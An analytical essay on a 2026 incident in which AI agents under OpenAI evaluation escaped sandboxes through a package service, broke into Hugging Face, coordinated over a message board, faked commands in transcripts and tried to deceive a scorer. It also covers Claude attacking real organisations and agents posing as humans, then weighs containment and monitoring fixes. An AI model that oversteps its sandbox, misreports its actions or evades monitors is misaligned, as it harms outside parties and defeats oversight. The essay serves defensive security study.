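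Messages between agents also affected what they were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised that it should not attack an outside company's systems, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI presents this as an example of how goals passed on by other agents could lead an agent into unintended behaviour.

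### Assumption: an agent that cannot do its task will give up

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the unsolved tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness the agent had to use does not allow a break-in. OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products offer.

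OpenAI and the investigators differ slightly on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

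Letting agents report that a task looks impossible might have reduced the pressure to cheat. But an agent rewarded in training only for solving tasks has little reason to make such a report.

### Assumption: a warning would lead someone to stop the tests

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The people who investigated it correctly identified the message board and its source, but had no reason to think this was worth stopping an evaluation for. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

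Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He writes that OpenAI did nothing about the May observation and acted in July only because the service had crashed. He adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing an operating system weakness that had been public for weeks. Agents later used a publicly known weakness of this kind to take over the underlying machine.

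OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors its models' reasoning, the text they write while working out what to do. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the person receiving it had stopped the run, which did not happen in June.

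The records were also not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were partly false because agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. All the examples they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, but they are a good reason to keep logs where agents can't influence them.

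### Assumption: rebuilding the service would end the problem

The July rebuild erased the message board but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. Some agents earned rewards for solving tasks in unintended ways, and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. In one of the training runs behind the model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became more common as training went on.

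A gap in a training sandbox is therefore worse than the same gap in a product. Closing it stops the model from using it during the current run, but the finished model may still be better at finding other gaps.

On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material from the attack that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrator control. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

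### What the production safeguards might have prevented

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Anthropic's tests of tempting sandboxes also showed a reduction, of 96%, or 25-fold.

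OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "could fall" leaves room for smaller effects in other cases. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the July incident, seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, since a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face passwords and tokens and shared them with the others.

OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on recordings from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording.

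Safeguards that change a model's behaviour can interfere with a test of its full ability because they may lower its score. Testers who leave them out must rely more on isolation. But a monitor that observes the model without changing its behaviour does not affect the score until it stops a run, so OpenAI could have used one without distorting the result.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes correspond fairly closely to the assumptions that failed.

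| Failed assumption | Change |
|---|---|
| The package service would only fetch packages | OpenAI removed the service from these sandboxes. High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a cached service that some tasks need |
| One network boundary would hold | There are separate limits at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and neither a run nor a compromised service should be able to change them |
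| Agents would stay inside their containers | High-risk code must run in a virtual machine |
| Agents would work separately | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that runs share, and training models to be more careful with messages from unverified sources |
| A warning would lead someone to stop the tests | Monitors aim to notify staff within 30 minutes. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity |
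| Staff could stop everything quickly | OpenAI is building tools that halt every run of a given kind across the company |

The rule about pausing may matter most, because when nobody is sure, a run should now stop instead of continuing by default as it did in June. This will also interrupt some harmless research.

These changes did not prevent another escape. In September, according to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used domain name lookups to contact an outside chatbot. The isolation relied on the false assumption that a service for looking up addresses would not also carry messages.

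### Assumptions that failed elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, Claude did have internet access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Claude targeted one company because it had the same name as a fictional company in the test.

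In another of the three incidents, which Willison considers the most worrying, Claude published harmful software on a public site. It ran on 15 real systems before the site removed it about an hour later.

The intended boundary did not exist in these runs, so Claude did not break one. The sandbox was assumed to match its description in the prompt, but it did not. Written limits can make a model much more careful, but this incorrect description made Claude less careful. A short test before each run, of the kind CoSAI recommends, would probably have shown that outside connections worked.

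Green also mentions a case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. The journalist Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes two more incidents:

- OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, in some edits imitating its administrator. Isolation between agents fails if they can all edit the same public page, even when they share nothing inside the company.
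- During security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Limits designed around computers do not cover a person whom an agent can persuade to help it.

Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it makes software sound human and hides the real issues. For Anthropic's runs, "misconfigured" would be more accurate.

### Whether complete mediation would have been enough

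*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about how a model will behave, so after a breach it looks for the missing check. The paper finds three failures at OpenAI. Mediation was incomplete because the agents' direct connections were checked, but those the package service made for them were not. The shared storage let information flow between runs that should have been isolated. Access meant for fetching packages allowed arbitrary requests, which violated least privilege. The paper concludes that OpenAI's implementation failed, but that the incident does not show that system-level containment is ineffective in general.

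The agent's failed attempt to connect directly on 9 July supports this view. A simple control blocked the direct connection, even against a very capable model, and the breach came through a complicated service that OpenAI had not treated as part of the boundary. If that route had not existed, there would have been no need to hide it from the model.

However, the diagnosis would fit almost any escape, because a reference monitor that an agent bypasses has, by definition, failed to check everything or to protect itself. The incident therefore cannot refute the principle. The practical question is whether anyone can build a system that meets it, which the paper concedes is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

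Some security specialists think the incident did not really test how hard it is to contain a capable model. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped in a similar way, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. The shared credential and the unpatched operating system support his view. But the agents also found several previously unreported weaknesses and broke into a second company's live systems. Better maintenance would have made the attack harder, but it would not have removed those weaknesses.

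### Instructions passed between agents

Green asks whether sandboxing is enough even if each sandbox holds. In a passage that Willison quotes, he compares the incident to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A text worm would need a message that takes over the agent reading it, and an agent that passes the message on. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left one another instructions that changed what the recipients did. Green suggests imagining the same incident with email, Slack or shared documents instead of the package service, and with personal agents belonging to different people instead of the test runs.

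According to Green, OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although nobody has yet seen this outside an experiment. The July messages also differed somewhat from a worm, because the agents were looking for help with a problem many of them shared and had good reason to read what they found. An agent that sorts someone's email has no such common purpose with the sender.

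Even so, the incident supports Green's main point. The message board used permissions the agents needed for their work, so isolating each sandbox more strictly would have made no difference. OpenAI could close the channel by giving agents a package store they can't write to. The owner of an email agent can't block writes in the same way, because the agent's job is to exchange messages.

This is a problem for sandboxes more than for system-level security as a whole. Flow labels, or the multi-agent version of CaMeL, could stop such messages from triggering a consequential action. But the agent would then need someone's approval to act on a legitimate request from a colleague's agent.

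### Whether several controls fail together

OpenAI concludes instead that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once.

The hard part is making protections independent of each other. In July, the package service helped separate agents both from the internet and from one another, so its failure defeated two protections that had seemed distinct. An organisation can look for this problem in advance by asking, for each component, which protections would remain if an attacker controlled it.

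Isolation is also more likely to fail when many agents try to break it. Suppose three independent controls each stop nine attempts in ten. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, but if 1,200 agents try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but once an agent finds a software flaw, the same method tends to work every time, and the agent can share it with the others on a message board.

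*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also recommends layers of defence, and differs from OpenAI's principle mainly in emphasis. OpenAI puts much effort into training models and monitoring their reasoning, whereas the paper accepts such measures only as additions to a boundary that would hold without them. The incident gives some support to both positions. Nothing in the package service would have stopped an agent for long if it kept trying, and the 100-fold reduction suggests that far fewer agents would have kept trying if OpenAI had told them the limits.

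In June, detection worked, but a person chose to let the run continue. More layers would not have fixed this. OpenAI's plan for responding to alarms addresses the problem directly, but so far only OpenAI can judge how well the plan works. Mickens praises both companies for publishing their accounts but notes that outsiders cannot fully verify them. The METR investigators did not check OpenAI's report because doing so was outside their assignment.

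### Whether small trusted components are affordable

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends small, purpose-built components because they have less to attack and are easier for people to analyse. This seems practical for the package service. Agents needed to download approved software, and a read-only mirror can provide it using a very simple program, with no administrator account that agents can reach. The main drawback is that tasks fail when a package is missing. OpenAI's decision to remove the commercial service from these sandboxes suggests that the company could manage without it, though it has not said how much work the removal disrupted.

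The layers underneath are harder to shrink. Every sandbox depends on a processor and usually on a hypervisor or a general-purpose kernel, which contain far more code than anyone can check completely. The tester quoted by Schneier on Security, whose model repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine, warns that even a harmless feature such as a display gives an attacker something more to exploit. Such features are easy to remove for an agent that never needs a screen. Going further means using a formally verified kernel such as seL4, which supports much less existing software, or extra hardware isolation like Airlock's, which reduced its prototype's network speed by more than half.

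A laboratory testing models for dangerous abilities can probably justify that expense, because it runs a limited set of tasks and knows in advance what they need. The expense is much harder to justify for an agent that has to browse the live web, use a company's ordinary software and answer messages, because most of what it depends on is large, changes often and belongs to someone else.
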